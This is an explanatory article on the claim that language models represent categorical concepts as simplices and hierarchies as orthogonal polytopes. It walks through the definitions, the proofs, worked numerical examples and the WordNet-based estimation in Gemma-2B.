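# Categorical concepts as simplices and polytopes in language models

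## Background: from one direction per concept to one shape per concept

A categorical concept is a property that takes one of several values, such as an animal's class (mammal, bird or fish) or a text's language (English, French or Russian). Large language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and much of interpretability research studies how these vectors represent concepts. Researchers usually describe a concept with two opposed values, such as male and female, as a direction in space. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended this description to concepts with many values. The paper proposes that each value has its own vector and that the concept is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid, with those vectors as its corners.

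### How a model scores the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, and Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, has about 256,000 of them. The layers of the network turn a text x into a context vector λ(x), the output of the final layer at the last position in the text. The model also stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in the vocabulary. To score y as the next token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the inner product λ(x)·γ(y), is the logit of y. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

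P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "dog", "robin" and "car", and vectors had only two entries. Let the context vector for "The child pointed at the" be (1, 2), and let the unembedding vectors be (1, 1) for "dog", (2, 0) for "robin" and (−1, 0.5) for "car". The logits are then 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent.

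The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. "Dog" is about 2.7 times as probable as "robin" because its logit is higher by 1, whatever the logit of "car". Adding a vector v to the context vector therefore changes the logarithm of P(y₁)/P(y₀) by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), which is the same for every text. Adding v = (1, 1), for example, raises the logits of "dog" and "robin" by 2 and lowers that of "car" by 0.5. The probability of "car" drops from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent, while "dog" stays 2.7 times as probable as "robin". In this small example, v is therefore a direction for "the next word is about an animal" that doesn't favour either animal over the other.

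### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that real models contain such directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The general claim that concepts correspond to directions in a model's vector space is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit Nelson Elhage and colleagues with popularising the term in 2022, and count 2 new papers that used it that year and 447 in 2025.

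Lee and colleagues also warn in their survey that people use the phrase loosely. The strong version, that all features of a network are directions, already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any failure can be counted as a feature the claim did not cover. Early findings also do not necessarily hold on other datasets. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation can be tested only if it names a model, layer, feature and dataset.

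Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had already made the hypothesis precise for concepts that pairs of words can express. They define a concept as a factor that can be changed in isolation. For example, the words in each of the pairs (man, woman) and (king, queen) ideally differ only in the concept male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of gender and language, whereas English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not.

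Before this work "linear representation" had at least three meanings. It could mean that the differences between paired words all point the same way. It could mean that a linear formula applied to the context vector predicts the concept, which is how a linear probe works. Or it could mean that adding a vector to the context vector changes the concept, a technique that researchers call steering. Park and colleagues proved that, for concepts with word pairs, the three meanings can be tied together. The resulting definition is easiest to state through steering. A vector v represents a binary concept W if, for every context vector and every positive number α, adding αv does two things:

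- it raises the probability that W takes its second value (female, say, in male⇒female);
- it leaves the probabilities of every concept causally separable from W exactly as they were.

Any positive multiple of v passes the same test, so the definition fixes a direction and says nothing of length.

They tested this on Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. They used 27 concepts, 22 from a standard collection of word analogies and the others mostly pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words, then checked whether a pair left out of the average lined up with the result. For every concept except thing⇒part, the pairs lined up far better than random pairs of words did. To illustrate steering, they gave the model "Long live the", which it was most likely to continue with "king". As they added more of the male⇒female direction to the context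 vector, "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" fell out of the top five. They ran similar interventions with the directions of all 27 concepts. Adding the male⇒female direction, for instance, raised the logit of "queen" relative to that of "king" but did not change the logit of "King", with a capital, relative to "king". All these interventions change the last vector before the softmax, where the effect on each logit follows the same arithmetic as in the three-token example.

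### Whitening and the causal inner product

To say that two directions are perpendicular, one needs an inner product on the space of vectors, and the model does not single one out. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector γ₀, and replace the two kinds of vector by

g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. The new logit is ℓ(x)·g(y) = λ(x)·γ(y) − λ(x)·γ₀. The matrix has cancelled. The leftover term λ(x)·γ₀ is the same for every token, so it multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax by the same factor and drops out, and every probability stays as it was.

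Angles, however, can change. In the three-token example, if A doubles the first entry of each unembedding vector and γ₀ is zero, the vectors become (2, 1), (4, 0) and (−2, 0.5), the context vector becomes (0.5, 2), and the logits are still 3, 2 and 0. But the angle between "dog" and "robin" shrinks from 45 degrees to about 27. Since the training objective depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities, as Park and colleagues pointed out in 2023, it gives no reason to trust one angle over the other.

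In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) classify geometric claims by the coordinate changes under which they remain true. Multiplying by an invertible matrix and adding a constant preserves straight lines, the dimensions of flat subspaces and how those subspaces intersect, but it doesn't generally preserve lengths or angles. A claim that two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on the choice of inner product.

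Park, Choe and Veitch chose their inner product based on meaning. They defined a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts have perpendicular directions. They proved that under such a product, the direction that separates paired words among the unembedding vectors is the same as the direction that steers the context vector. To find a causal inner product, they also assumed that causally separable concepts are nearly independent across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a word drawn uniformly at random is French should tell you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this assumption they derived a condition that links the inner product to Cov(γ), the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which measures how strongly each pair of entries varies together across the vocabulary.

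The condition does not pin down a single answer. It leaves d free positive numbers, where d is the number of entries in a vector, and the paper offers no principle for setting them. The three researchers set them all to 1, which gives the inner product of u and w as u·Cov(γ)⁻¹w. In practice one gets the same effect by whitening, that is, by recentring and rescaling the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

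where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector. After whitening, the cloud of tokens has its centre at zero and spreads equally in every direction, and ordinary perpendicularity in the new coordinates is perpendicularity under the causal inner product. From here on, ℓ(x) and g(y) stand for the vectors after this change.

In LLaMA-2, the estimated directions for most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular. Directions for verb forms visibly clustered together, as did those for language pairs, and the concepts within each of these groups are not separable from one another. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Lee and colleagues note, random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The change of coordinates is still used, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from it.

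### Where word pairs run out

The construction needs two words that differ only in the concept. No such pair exists for "is an animal". Many words name non-animals, such as "chair" and "cloud", but none of them is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as another concept that no pair of tokens captures. It also raises the reverse problem, that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in sex, but they are also different playing cards.

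The concept {mammal, bird, fish} has too many values to be described by directions alone. Going from mammal to bird and then from bird to fish should be the same as going from mammal to fish, but directions without lengths cannot be added, because the sum can point anywhere between them depending on the length chosen for each. To place the three values relative to one another, each value needs a vector with a definite length, which a theorem in the 2024 paper provides.

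### Polytopes, simplices and affine independence

Once every value has such a vector, the values are points in space, and the shape they span is their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. In the plane, this is the region a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose. The convex hull of v₀, v₁, …, vₖ₋₁ consists of every weighted average t₀v₀ + t₁v₁ + … + tₖ₋₁vₖ₋₁ whose weights are at least zero and sum to 1. The convex hull of finitely many points is called a polytope.

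Points are affinely independent if the differences v₁ − v₀, v₂ − v₀, …, vₖ₋₁ − v₀ are linearly independent, meaning no difference is a linear combination of the others. A polytope with affinely independent corners is a simplex, and a simplex with k corners spans k − 1 dimensions. Two distinct points give a line segment, three points that do not share a line give a triangle, and four points that do not share a plane give a tetrahedron. The sides can differ in length. A square is a polytope but not a simplex, because its four corners span only two dimensions. If its corners are a, b, c and d in order, the step from a to b is the same as the step from d to c, so b − a = c − d.

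Under the word-pair hypothesis, the difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "reine" and "roi", because the four tokens combine two binary concepts, sex and language. They therefore lie in one plane and cannot be the corners of a simplex. We don't expect this of mammal, bird, fish and reptile, since nothing makes the step from mammal to bird the same as the step from fish to reptile. If the four animal classes form a tetrahedron, no combination of three can reproduce the fourth.

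Being a simplex is a weak condition. Points that form a simplex still form one after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so the property, unlike a right angle, does not depend on whitening. A handful of points in a space of a thousand or more dimensions will also almost always be affinely independent, and so form a simplex, unless something confines them to a lower-dimensional subspace.

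### WordNet

To find the corner for "mammal", one needs to know which words are about mammals. Park and colleagues drew their word lists from WordNet, an English lexical database. WordNet groups words of roughly the same meaning into synsets, or sets of synonyms, and links each noun or verb synset to more general ones. One sense of "dog", for example, lies under canine, then carnivore, and eventually mammal and animal. Park and colleagues treated each synset as an attribute w and defined its word set Y(w) as all the words in the synsets below it. Y(mammal) then contains "dog", and so does Y(animal), because every mammal word is also an animal word.

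WordNet is an imperfect fit for a language model. It separates the senses of a word, so "bass" the fish and "bass" the instrument belong to different synsets, while a model has a single unembedding vector for the token. Its hierarchy also suits concrete things better than abstract ones. A conifer is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant, but emotions such as fear and happiness are harder to classify this way.

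### The proposal

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch, all at the University of Chicago, proposed that a language model represents a categorical concept as a polytope, the convex hull of its values' vectors, with one corner per value. They proposed that for a "natural" concept this polytope is a simplex. They also proposed that a parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the differences among its children's vectors, so moving the context vector towards "animal" doesn't change the relative probabilities of "mammal" and "bird". They presented the work at workshops in 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

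Both claims concern the space that the final layer shares with the vocabulary, because the argument depends entirely on the softmax. Park and colleagues did not address earlier layers, but Lee and colleagues report that most experiments that look for linear structure find it most clearly in those layers.

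## Proofs: how a yes/no feature becomes a vector with a length

The corners of the proposed polytope are vectors, but the 2023 definition of a linear representation gives only directions. To get lengths as well, Park and colleagues tightened the definition so that it covers concepts nested inside one another, then proved that the vocabulary determines a length under the new definition. The proofs show that the geometry follows if a direction with the right steering behaviour exists, but they don't show that a trained model contains such directions.

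### A stricter definition of steering

The older definition accepts vectors that mix in other concepts, as the three-token model from the background section shows. The model's context vector gave "dog", "robin" and "car" the logits 3, 2 and 0, and adding (1, 1) raised both animals' logits by 2. Adding (2, 1) instead changes the logits by +3, +4 and −1.5, to 6, 6 and −1.5. The next word is now almost certain to be an animal, so (2, 1) steers toward "animal". But it also mixes in some "bird", since "dog" used to be 2.7 times as probable as "robin" and the two are now equally probable.

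The 2023 definition doesn't rule this out, because it protects only concepts that are causally separable from the one we steer. Mammal⇒bird is not separable from "is an animal", since no word is both a mammal and a non-animal. Park and colleagues therefore extended the protection to nested concepts. They call an attribute z subordinate to an attribute w if every word with z also has w, that is, if Y(z) ⊆ Y(w). For example, "mammal" is subordinate to "animal". A concept with several values is subordinate to another concept if all its values fall under a single value of the other. The contrast parrot⇒eagle is subordinate to {mammal, bird, fish}, because parrots and eagles are both birds. Dog⇒eagle is not subordinate to bird⇒mammal, because dogs are mammals and eagles are birds.

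Like the 2023 definition, Definition 3 in the 2024 paper requires that adding any positive multiple of the vector raise the probability of the concept's second value. For a feature such as "is an animal", this is the probability that the next word has the attribute. The 2023 definition also required the probabilities of causally separable concepts to stay unchanged, and the 2024 definition extends this condition to subordinate concepts.

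For concepts with word pairs nothing is new. Male⇒female has no subordinate concepts, so the two definitions agree.

The protective condition is about conditional probabilities. Steering toward "animal" raises the total probability of mammal words and of bird words and lowers that of all other words, but it must not change the probability of "mammal" given that the next word is a mammal or a bird. The proofs express this condition in terms of odds.

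### Every animal word has the same inner product

Take a linear representation of "is an animal", scale it to length 1 and call the result u. Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper is that there is then a positive number b and a choice of origin for the unembedding vectors such that

u·g(y) = b for every animal word y, and u·g(y) = 0 for every other token.

The same holds for any attribute w, with its own number b_w. The proof uses only the softmax fact from the background section that adding u to any context vector changes log(P(y₁)/P(y₀)) by u·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

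We can treat the choice between "dog" and "robin" as a concept with one word per value. Both words are animals, so this concept is subordinate to "animal", and adding u must not change the odds between them. Therefore u·(g(robin) − g(dog)) = 0, which means g(dog) and g(robin) have the same inner product with u. The same argument applies to any two animal words, so they all have the same inner product with u, c₁.

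The same argument applies to two non-animals, "chair" and "cloud". Both fall under the value "not an animal", so the choice between them is also subordinate, and all non-animal words share a value c₀.

Adding αu raises every animal logit by αc₁ and every other logit by αc₀, which multiplies the odds of animal against non-animal by exp(α(c₁ − c₀)). Under Definition 3 those odds must go up, so the gap b = c₁ − c₀ is positive.

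The zero comes from the choice of origin. Subtracting the same vector from every unembedding vector doesn't change the model's probabilities. Because u has length 1, subtracting c₀u lowers every inner product with u by c₀, which moves non-animal words from c₀ to 0 and animal words to b. In the three-token model, u is (1, 1)/√2, and the inner product with u is 1.41 for "dog" and "robin" and −0.35 for "car". The shift brings "car" to 0 and the two animals to b, which is 1.77.

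This argument gives each feature a separate origin, but a polytope needs one origin for all its corners. Park and colleagues show that if d features have linearly independent directions, where d is the number of entries in a vector, exactly one origin makes the non-members' inner product zero for every feature. Placing the origin at the vector of a token that has none of the attributes, perhaps a punctuation mark, would also give these zeros. That token is a non-member for every feature, and a feature's non-members all have the same inner product with its direction, so that inner product becomes zero.

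In practice, Park and colleagues centre on the average unembedding vector, which introduces a small error. If one token in a hundred is an animal word, the average token has the value b/100 instead of 0, an error of 1% of b. If a tenth of the vocabulary shared an attribute, the error would be 10%.

For "is an animal" to have an exact representation in Gemma-2B, all of the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would have to lie on two parallel hyperplanes. No choice of the 2,048 numbers in u will work if the tokens aren't already arranged that way. Park and colleagues think gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model, is unlikely to find exact representations. They expect the inner products to scatter around b for animal words and around 0 for the rest, with a variance small enough to keep the two groups well apart.

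### A length for each feature

The number b is the distance between the two sheets, which is the length the theory was missing. In Definition 5, the vector for an attribute w is its direction scaled to length b_w. The vector for "animal", v_animal, is the shortest step from the sheet of non-animal words to the sheet of animal words. Its inner product is b·b = b² with an animal word and 0 with any other word. Dividing by the squared length of v_animal, which is also b², gives 1 for members and 0 for non-members. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe inner products of this kind as "clean membership readouts".

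The length describes how the vocabulary is laid out. It doesn't determine how strongly to steer, since every positive multiple of v_animal still meets Definition 3. It also depends on the coordinates. Doubling every unembedding vector and halving every context vector would leave the model's output unchanged but double every b_w, so the lengths have meaning only relative to a choice of coordinates, such as whitened ones.

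If several directions satisfy Definition 3, the vector representation in Definition 5 is the one with the largest b_w. Such ties can arise when the token vectors don't span the whole space. Suppose every token vector has a zero in its fourth entry. Then adding (1, 1, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 1, 5) changes a given token's logit by the same amount, so we couldn't distinguish the two from any text. If animal words have an inner product of 3 with both, then scaling each vector to length 1 gives b = 1.73 for (1, 1, 1, 0) and b = 0.57 for (1, 1, 1, 5), so the rule selects (1, 1, 1, 0).

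### From vectors to contrasts and polytopes

Directions without lengths can't be added or subtracted. Now that each value has a vector with a definite length, the step from "mammal" to "bird" is uniquely defined as the difference v_bird − v_mammal.

Corollary 6 is that this difference is a linear representation of the contrast mammal⇒bird. Adding it to a context vector has an effect one can read straight off Theorem 4:

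- every bird logit rises by b_bird²;
- every mammal logit falls by b_mammal²;
- every other logit stays where it was.

Bird words become more likely relative to mammal words. The odds of "eagle" against "parrot", "dog" against "cat" and "trout" against "chair" do not change, as Definition 3 requires. The calculation assumes that no word has both attributes. Fish⇒instrument would violate this assumption, because "bass" belongs to both word sets. The logit of "bass" would change by b_instrument² − b_fish², while that of "trout" would fall by b_fish², so the odds between these two fish words would change.

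The result extends to any number of values. With k values, the k − 1 differences between one corner and each of the others span a subspace. Park and colleagues prove that all words with the same value have the same projection onto this subspace, and that words outside the concept project to zero. Moving a context vector within the subspace therefore shifts probability among mammals, birds and fish without changing the relative odds of words within each group.

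Under Definition 7, the corners of a concept's polytope are the vector representations of its values. The definition doesn't require the values to be related, so {dog, sandwich, running} has a polytope too. Park and colleagues also prove that when the model can set the values' probabilities freely, the polytope is a simplex.

### A worked example

All of this can be checked by hand on an invented vocabulary whose word vectors have three entries each. Every mammal word is at (3, 0, 0), every bird word at (0, 3, 0), every fish word at (0, 0, 3) and every other word at the origin. Words in the same class have the same vector, so this model couldn't distinguish "dog" from "cat". A real model would use more entries for that.

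For "mammal", the direction (1, 0, 0) has inner product 3 with mammal words and 0 with everything else, so b is 3 and the vector representation is (3, 0, 0), the point where the mammal words are. Similarly, v_bird is (0, 3, 0) and v_fish is (0, 0, 3). "Animal" needs a direction that has the same inner product with words from all three classes, which is (1, 1, 1). Scaled to length 1, this direction has inner product 3/√3 = √3 with every animal word, so v_animal has length √3 and equals (1, 1, 1).

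Adding each vector to a context vector changes the logits as follows.

| Words | Position | Add v_animal = (1, 1, 1) | Add v_mammal = (3, 0, 0) | Add v_bird − v_mammal = (−3, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammals | (3, 0, 0) | +3 | +9 | −9 |
| birds | (0, 3, 0) | +3 | 0 | +9 |
| fish | (0, 0, 3) | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| others | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are either b² or 0, where b² is 3 for "animal" and 9 for each class. The entries for the difference v_bird − v_mammal are +9, −9 and 0, as Corollary 6 predicts.

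In a context where mammals have 10% of the probability, birds 5%, fish 5% and other words 80%, adding v_animal multiplies the odds of any animal word against any non-animal word by e³, about 20. The new shares are 41.7% for mammals, 20.85% each for birds and fish, and 16.6% for the rest. All three animal classes have become more probable, and mammals are still twice as probable as birds.

Adding all of v_bird − v_mammal would multiply the odds of bird against mammal by e¹⁸, about 66 million. Adding a ninth of it raises bird logits by 1 and lowers mammal logits by 1. Applied to the original context, this changes the shares to 3.6% for mammals, 13.3% for birds, 4.9% for fish and 78.2% for other words. The share of fish falls slightly because the total must be 100%, but other words together are still 16 times as probable as fish.

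The polytope of {mammal, bird, fish} is the triangle with corners (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). It is equilateral because the three class vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. The definitions don't guarantee either property.

### The triangle and the animal vector

All three corners lie in the plane where the entries add up to 3. The animal vector runs from the origin to the triangle's centre and meets the plane at a right angle. For example, it is perpendicular to the side (−3, 3, 0), since (1, 1, 1)·(−3, 3, 0) = 0. Each corner is the animal vector plus a step within the plane. The mammal corner, for instance, is (1, 1, 1) + (2, −1, −1).

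Theorem 8 in the paper, hierarchical orthogonality, generalizes this result. If "mammal" and "bird" are both subordinate to "animal", then v_animal is perpendicular to v_mammal − v_animal and to v_bird − v_animal, and hence to v_bird − v_mammal. The polytope of an attribute's children therefore lies in a hyperplane perpendicular to the attribute's vector.

The same thing happens one level up. If we add a fourth entry to the example and put plant words at (0, 0, 0, 3), the concept {plant, animal} is a segment from (0, 0, 0, 3) to (1, 1, 1, 0). Its direction, (1, 1, 1, −3), is perpendicular to every side of the animal triangle, so the one-dimensional segment and the two-dimensional triangle together span three dimensions. Because {plant, animal} and {mammal, bird, fish} have separate dimensions, a context vector can move along the segment without moving within the triangle. This is why Park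 and colleagues describe a hierarchy as a direct sum of polytopes.

The proof of Theorem 8 begins with the logit changes that v_mammal − v_animal causes, which in the example are +6 for mammals, −3 for other animals and 0 for non-animals. In general they are b_mammal² − b_animal², −b_animal² and 0. (The paper omits the squares here but includes them in a later proof, and the argument works either way.) The difference therefore represents the contrast between other animals and mammals, which is subordinate to "animal". Park and colleagues then use the property of the causal inner product. They argue that if v_animal weren't perpendicular to this difference, adding v_animal would change the odds of mammals against other animals, which would violate Definition 3.

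Unchanged odds and Theorem 4 are not enough to prove the right angle in Theorem 8. Adding v_animal changes the log odds of "robin" against "dog" by v_animal·(g(robin) − g(dog)). Definition 3 requires this change to be zero, so v_animal is perpendicular to differences between the *unembedding vectors* of animal words. Theorem 8 is about differences between *vector representations*, such as v_bird − v_mammal, which need not be parallel to differences between unembedding vectors.

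Adding a parent concept's vector can leave the odds between its child concepts unchanged even when that vector is not orthogonal to the difference between the children's vectors. For example, put mammal words at (3, 0), bird words at (3, 3) and all other words at the origin. Then v_animal = (3, 0), v_bird = (0, 3) and v_mammal = (1.5, −1.5) all satisfy Theorem 4 exactly. Adding v_animal raises the logits of mammal and bird words by 9, so the odds of mammal against bird don't change. But v_bird − v_mammal is (−1.5, 4.5), and its inner product with v_animal is −4.5, not 0.

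The causal inner product is meant to close this gap by making the direction that separates words the same as the direction that steers the model. But the 2023 proof of that property covers only concepts with word pairs. "Mammal" and "animal" have no such pairs, and the 2024 proof assumes the property still holds.

The right coordinates can make the assumption true. In the two-entry example, we can change coordinates to keep mammal words at (3, 0) and move bird words to (0, 3) without affecting any probability. The vectors become (3, 0) for "mammal", (0, 3) for "bird" and (1.5, 1.5) for "animal", and the right angle appears. But a language model has thousands of hierarchies, and a single change of coordinates must work for all of them. Whitening estimates that change. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same method more cautiously, treating near-zero inner products between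 languages as approximate separability and larger ones as a sign that the concepts are still associated.

### Siblings

The worked example also differs from what Park and colleagues report about sibling concepts, meaning concepts with the same parent. In the example, v_mammal and v_bird are perpendicular. Park and colleagues predict that they should be clearly similar, because each is v_animal plus a part perpendicular to it. In Gemma, they found that the vectors for siblings do have clearly positive cosine similarity.

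Hierarchical orthogonality alone doesn't imply the prediction. In the example, v_mammal is (1, 1, 1) + (2, −1, −1) and v_bird is (1, 1, 1) + (−1, 2, −1). The common part contributes +3 to their inner product and the remainders contribute −3, so the inner product is 0. Siblings are similar only if the contribution from their remainders doesn't cancel the contribution from their common part.

The example covers only one arrangement, but a short argument suggests that the cancellation is general when both theorems hold exactly. Let p be the multiple of v_mammal that raises every mammal logit by 1, and q the multiple of v_bird that raises every bird logit by 1. Adding p + q raises the logit of every word that is a mammal or a bird by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so p + q is the direction for the attribute "mammal or bird". "Mammal" is subordinate to this attribute. The vector representation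 of "mammal" is p/‖p‖², and that of "mammal or bird" is (p + q)/‖p + q‖². Hierarchical orthogonality between them gives (p + q)·p = p·p, so q·p = 0 and the mammal and bird vectors must be perpendicular.

The exact statements probably hold only loosely in Gemma. Not counting "mammal or bird" as a proper attribute would also avoid the problem, but Definition 2 of the paper requires only a set of words, and the proof of Theorem 8 uses "animal but not mammal".

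The example shows how that could look if mammal words move to (3, 1, 1), bird words to (1, 3, 1) and fish words to (1, 1, 3), and each class's vector is the average position of its words. Park and colleagues note that their estimated vectors are close to such averages. The cosine similarity between "mammal" and "bird" is now 7/11, or 0.64. The vector for "animal" is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), which is still perpendicular to the triangle. Adding the bird vector minus the mammal vector raises bird logits by 4, lowers mammal logits by 4 and still leaves fish logits unchanged.

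The mammal vector (3, 1, 1) does not satisfy the zero condition in Theorem 4. Its inner product is 11 with mammal words and 0 with "chair", but 7 with bird and fish words. Steering toward "mammal" with this vector would therefore also make "robin" more probable relative to "chair", which violates Definition 3. An exact mammal vector exists along (4, −1, −1), but its cosine similarity with its bird counterpart is negative, whereas Park and colleagues measured a positive one.

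The similarity between siblings in Gemma therefore suggests that the measured vectors satisfy Theorem 4 well for unrelated words and less well for words of a sibling class. That would be a systematic offset, whereas Park and colleagues expected random scatter around zero. Their check of the zero used words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and so few of those are birds that the result would barely change if bird words scored well above zero on "mammal". Nava and Wyart also regard the geometry as approximate, and argue that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

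## Measurement: estimating the corners from WordNet in Gemma and Llama

The theorems in the last section assume directions that a trained model may contain only approximately, or not at all. To test for these directions in Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each of 957 WordNet concepts and evaluated the vectors on held-out words. The procedure needs only the model's unembedding matrix and a list of words for each concept, so it doesn't involve running any text through the model.

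### From synsets to word sets

Park and colleagues first whitened Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. The inner products of any fixed vector with the whitened vectors then have mean zero, and their variance is 1 if the fixed vector has length 1.

WordNet labels each synset with a word, a part of speech and a sense number, so mammal.n.01 is the first sense of the noun "mammal". Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms to each synset's word set, since Gemma can have separate tokens for "dog", "dogs" and "Dog". They used only tokens that begin with a space, because Gemma normally starts a new word with such a token, whereas "dog" without the space may be the end of a longer word. The set for mammal.n.01 contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", each with a leading space.

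Park and colleagues then dropped every synset with fewer than 50 words in the vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. WordNet 3.0 contains 82,115 noun synsets, so they kept fewer than 1% of them. The remaining synsets are mostly broad concepts, because a narrow one rarely has 50 single-token words below it. Where a parent had only one child, they merged the two into one feature.

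The threshold counts word forms, not separate nouns. "Dog" can contribute four tokens ("dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs"), so 13 nouns could clear it. This affects how much the main test shows.

### The estimator

The goal is to find a direction that has the same inner product with every word in the set, as described in Theorem 4. The average of the words' vectors points toward the set but doesn't account for how the words differ from one another. If mammal words vary a lot along some direction, and the average has a large component along it, their inner products with the average will also vary a lot.

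Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates groups of points. Let μ be the average of the set's whitened vectors and C their covariance matrix, which records how the words scatter around μ. The estimate is

v = (u·μ) u, with u = C⁻¹μ / ‖C⁻¹μ‖.

Multiplying μ by C⁻¹ gives more weight to the components on which the words vary less. Dividing the result by its length gives a unit vector u. The set's average inner product with u is then used as the length of the estimated vector, which corresponds to b_w in Theorem 4. Ordinary discriminant analysis also considers the scatter of the second group, which here is the rest of the vocabulary. After whitening, that scatter is nearly the same in every direction, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

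Suppose, for example, there are four mammal words whose vectors have two entries each, as in the table below. Their average is μ = (2, 1). The first entry has variance 1, the second has variance 0.25, and their covariance is zero, so C = diag(1, 0.25). Then C⁻¹μ = (2/1, 1/0.25) = (2, 4), which has length √20 ≈ 4.47. Dividing by this length gives u = (0.447, 0.894), and u·μ = 1.789. The estimate is v = 1.789·(0.447, 0.894) = (0.8, 1.6).

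We can score each word by dividing its inner product with v by ‖v‖², which is 3.2 here. Theorem 4 predicts a score of 1 for every member of the set and 0 for every other token.

| Word | Whitened vector | Score with the plain average (2, 1) | Score with the estimate (0.8, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| cat | (3, 0.5) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| horse | (1, 1.5) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| whale | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

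The scores have a standard deviation of 0.41 with the plain average and 0.35 with the estimate, and no other direction gives a smaller one. In Gemma, Park and colleagues also found a larger variance with the plain average. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* reports a similar result on a different task, judging whether one WordNet concept falls under another from the model's vectors alone. Directions fitted to tell members from non-members did better than averages in every WordNet domain, on both LLaMA-3 and Gemma. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, were 77.1 for animals in LLaMA and 75.6 for food in Gemma.

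The covariance matrix C is hard to estimate from real data. For vectors of 2,048 entries it has about 2.1 million distinct numbers, while 50 words supply only 102,400. The raw estimate therefore has zero variance in almost every direction and cannot be inverted. Park and colleagues instead used Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf's 2004 method, which blends the raw covariance with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction and chooses the weights from the data.

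In the four-word example, a half-and-half blend with the equal-variance matrix changes C to diag(0.81, 0.44) and the estimate to (1.57, 1.46), about midway between (0.8, 1.6) and the average, (2, 1). If all the weight goes to the equal-variance matrix, the estimate is exactly the average. With so few words per dimension, we should expect heavy blending, which would explain why Park and colleagues found that their vectors were close to averages.

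### What the held-out test can show

The average word in the table scores exactly 1 by construction, so its score isn't evidence for anything. Since v = (u·μ)u, both v·μ and ‖v‖² equal (u·μ)². Their ratio is therefore 1 for any direction u that isn't perpendicular to μ. With u = (0, 1), for example, v is (0, 1) and the average word still scores 1.

In 2,048 dimensions, giving each of 50 words a score of exactly 1 means solving 50 equations in 2,048 unknowns, which is always possible if the words' vectors are linearly independent. One could do this even for 50 words chosen at random from a dictionary.

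Scores near 0 for random words are almost as uninformative, because whitening centres the vocabulary on zero, which makes the average score over all tokens 0 for any v. The standard deviation of those scores is exactly 1/‖v‖, so a longer measured vector separates members from other tokens more sharply. But the variance along any direction is 1, so if a fraction p of the vocabulary has the attribute, the vector can be at most √((1 − p)/p) long. Broad concepts therefore cannot separate as cleanly as narrow ones. For an attribute that covers 1% of the vocabulary, the maximum length is 9.9 and the standard deviation is at least 0.1. For one that covers 10%, the maximum length is 3 and the standard deviation is at least 0.33.

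For each synset, Park and colleagues estimated the vector from 70% of the words, then scored the remaining 30% along with words drawn at random from the vocabulary. They report that the held-out words score close to 1 and the random words close to 0. When they repeated the analysis after randomly reassigning the unembedding vectors to words, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "of", the held-out words scored close to 0.

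| Words | Score with the real vectors | Score with shuffled vectors | Does the method fix the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| training words | 1 | 1 | yes, exactly |
| held-out words | close to 1 | close to 0 | no |
| random words | close to 0 | close to 0 | yes, nearly |

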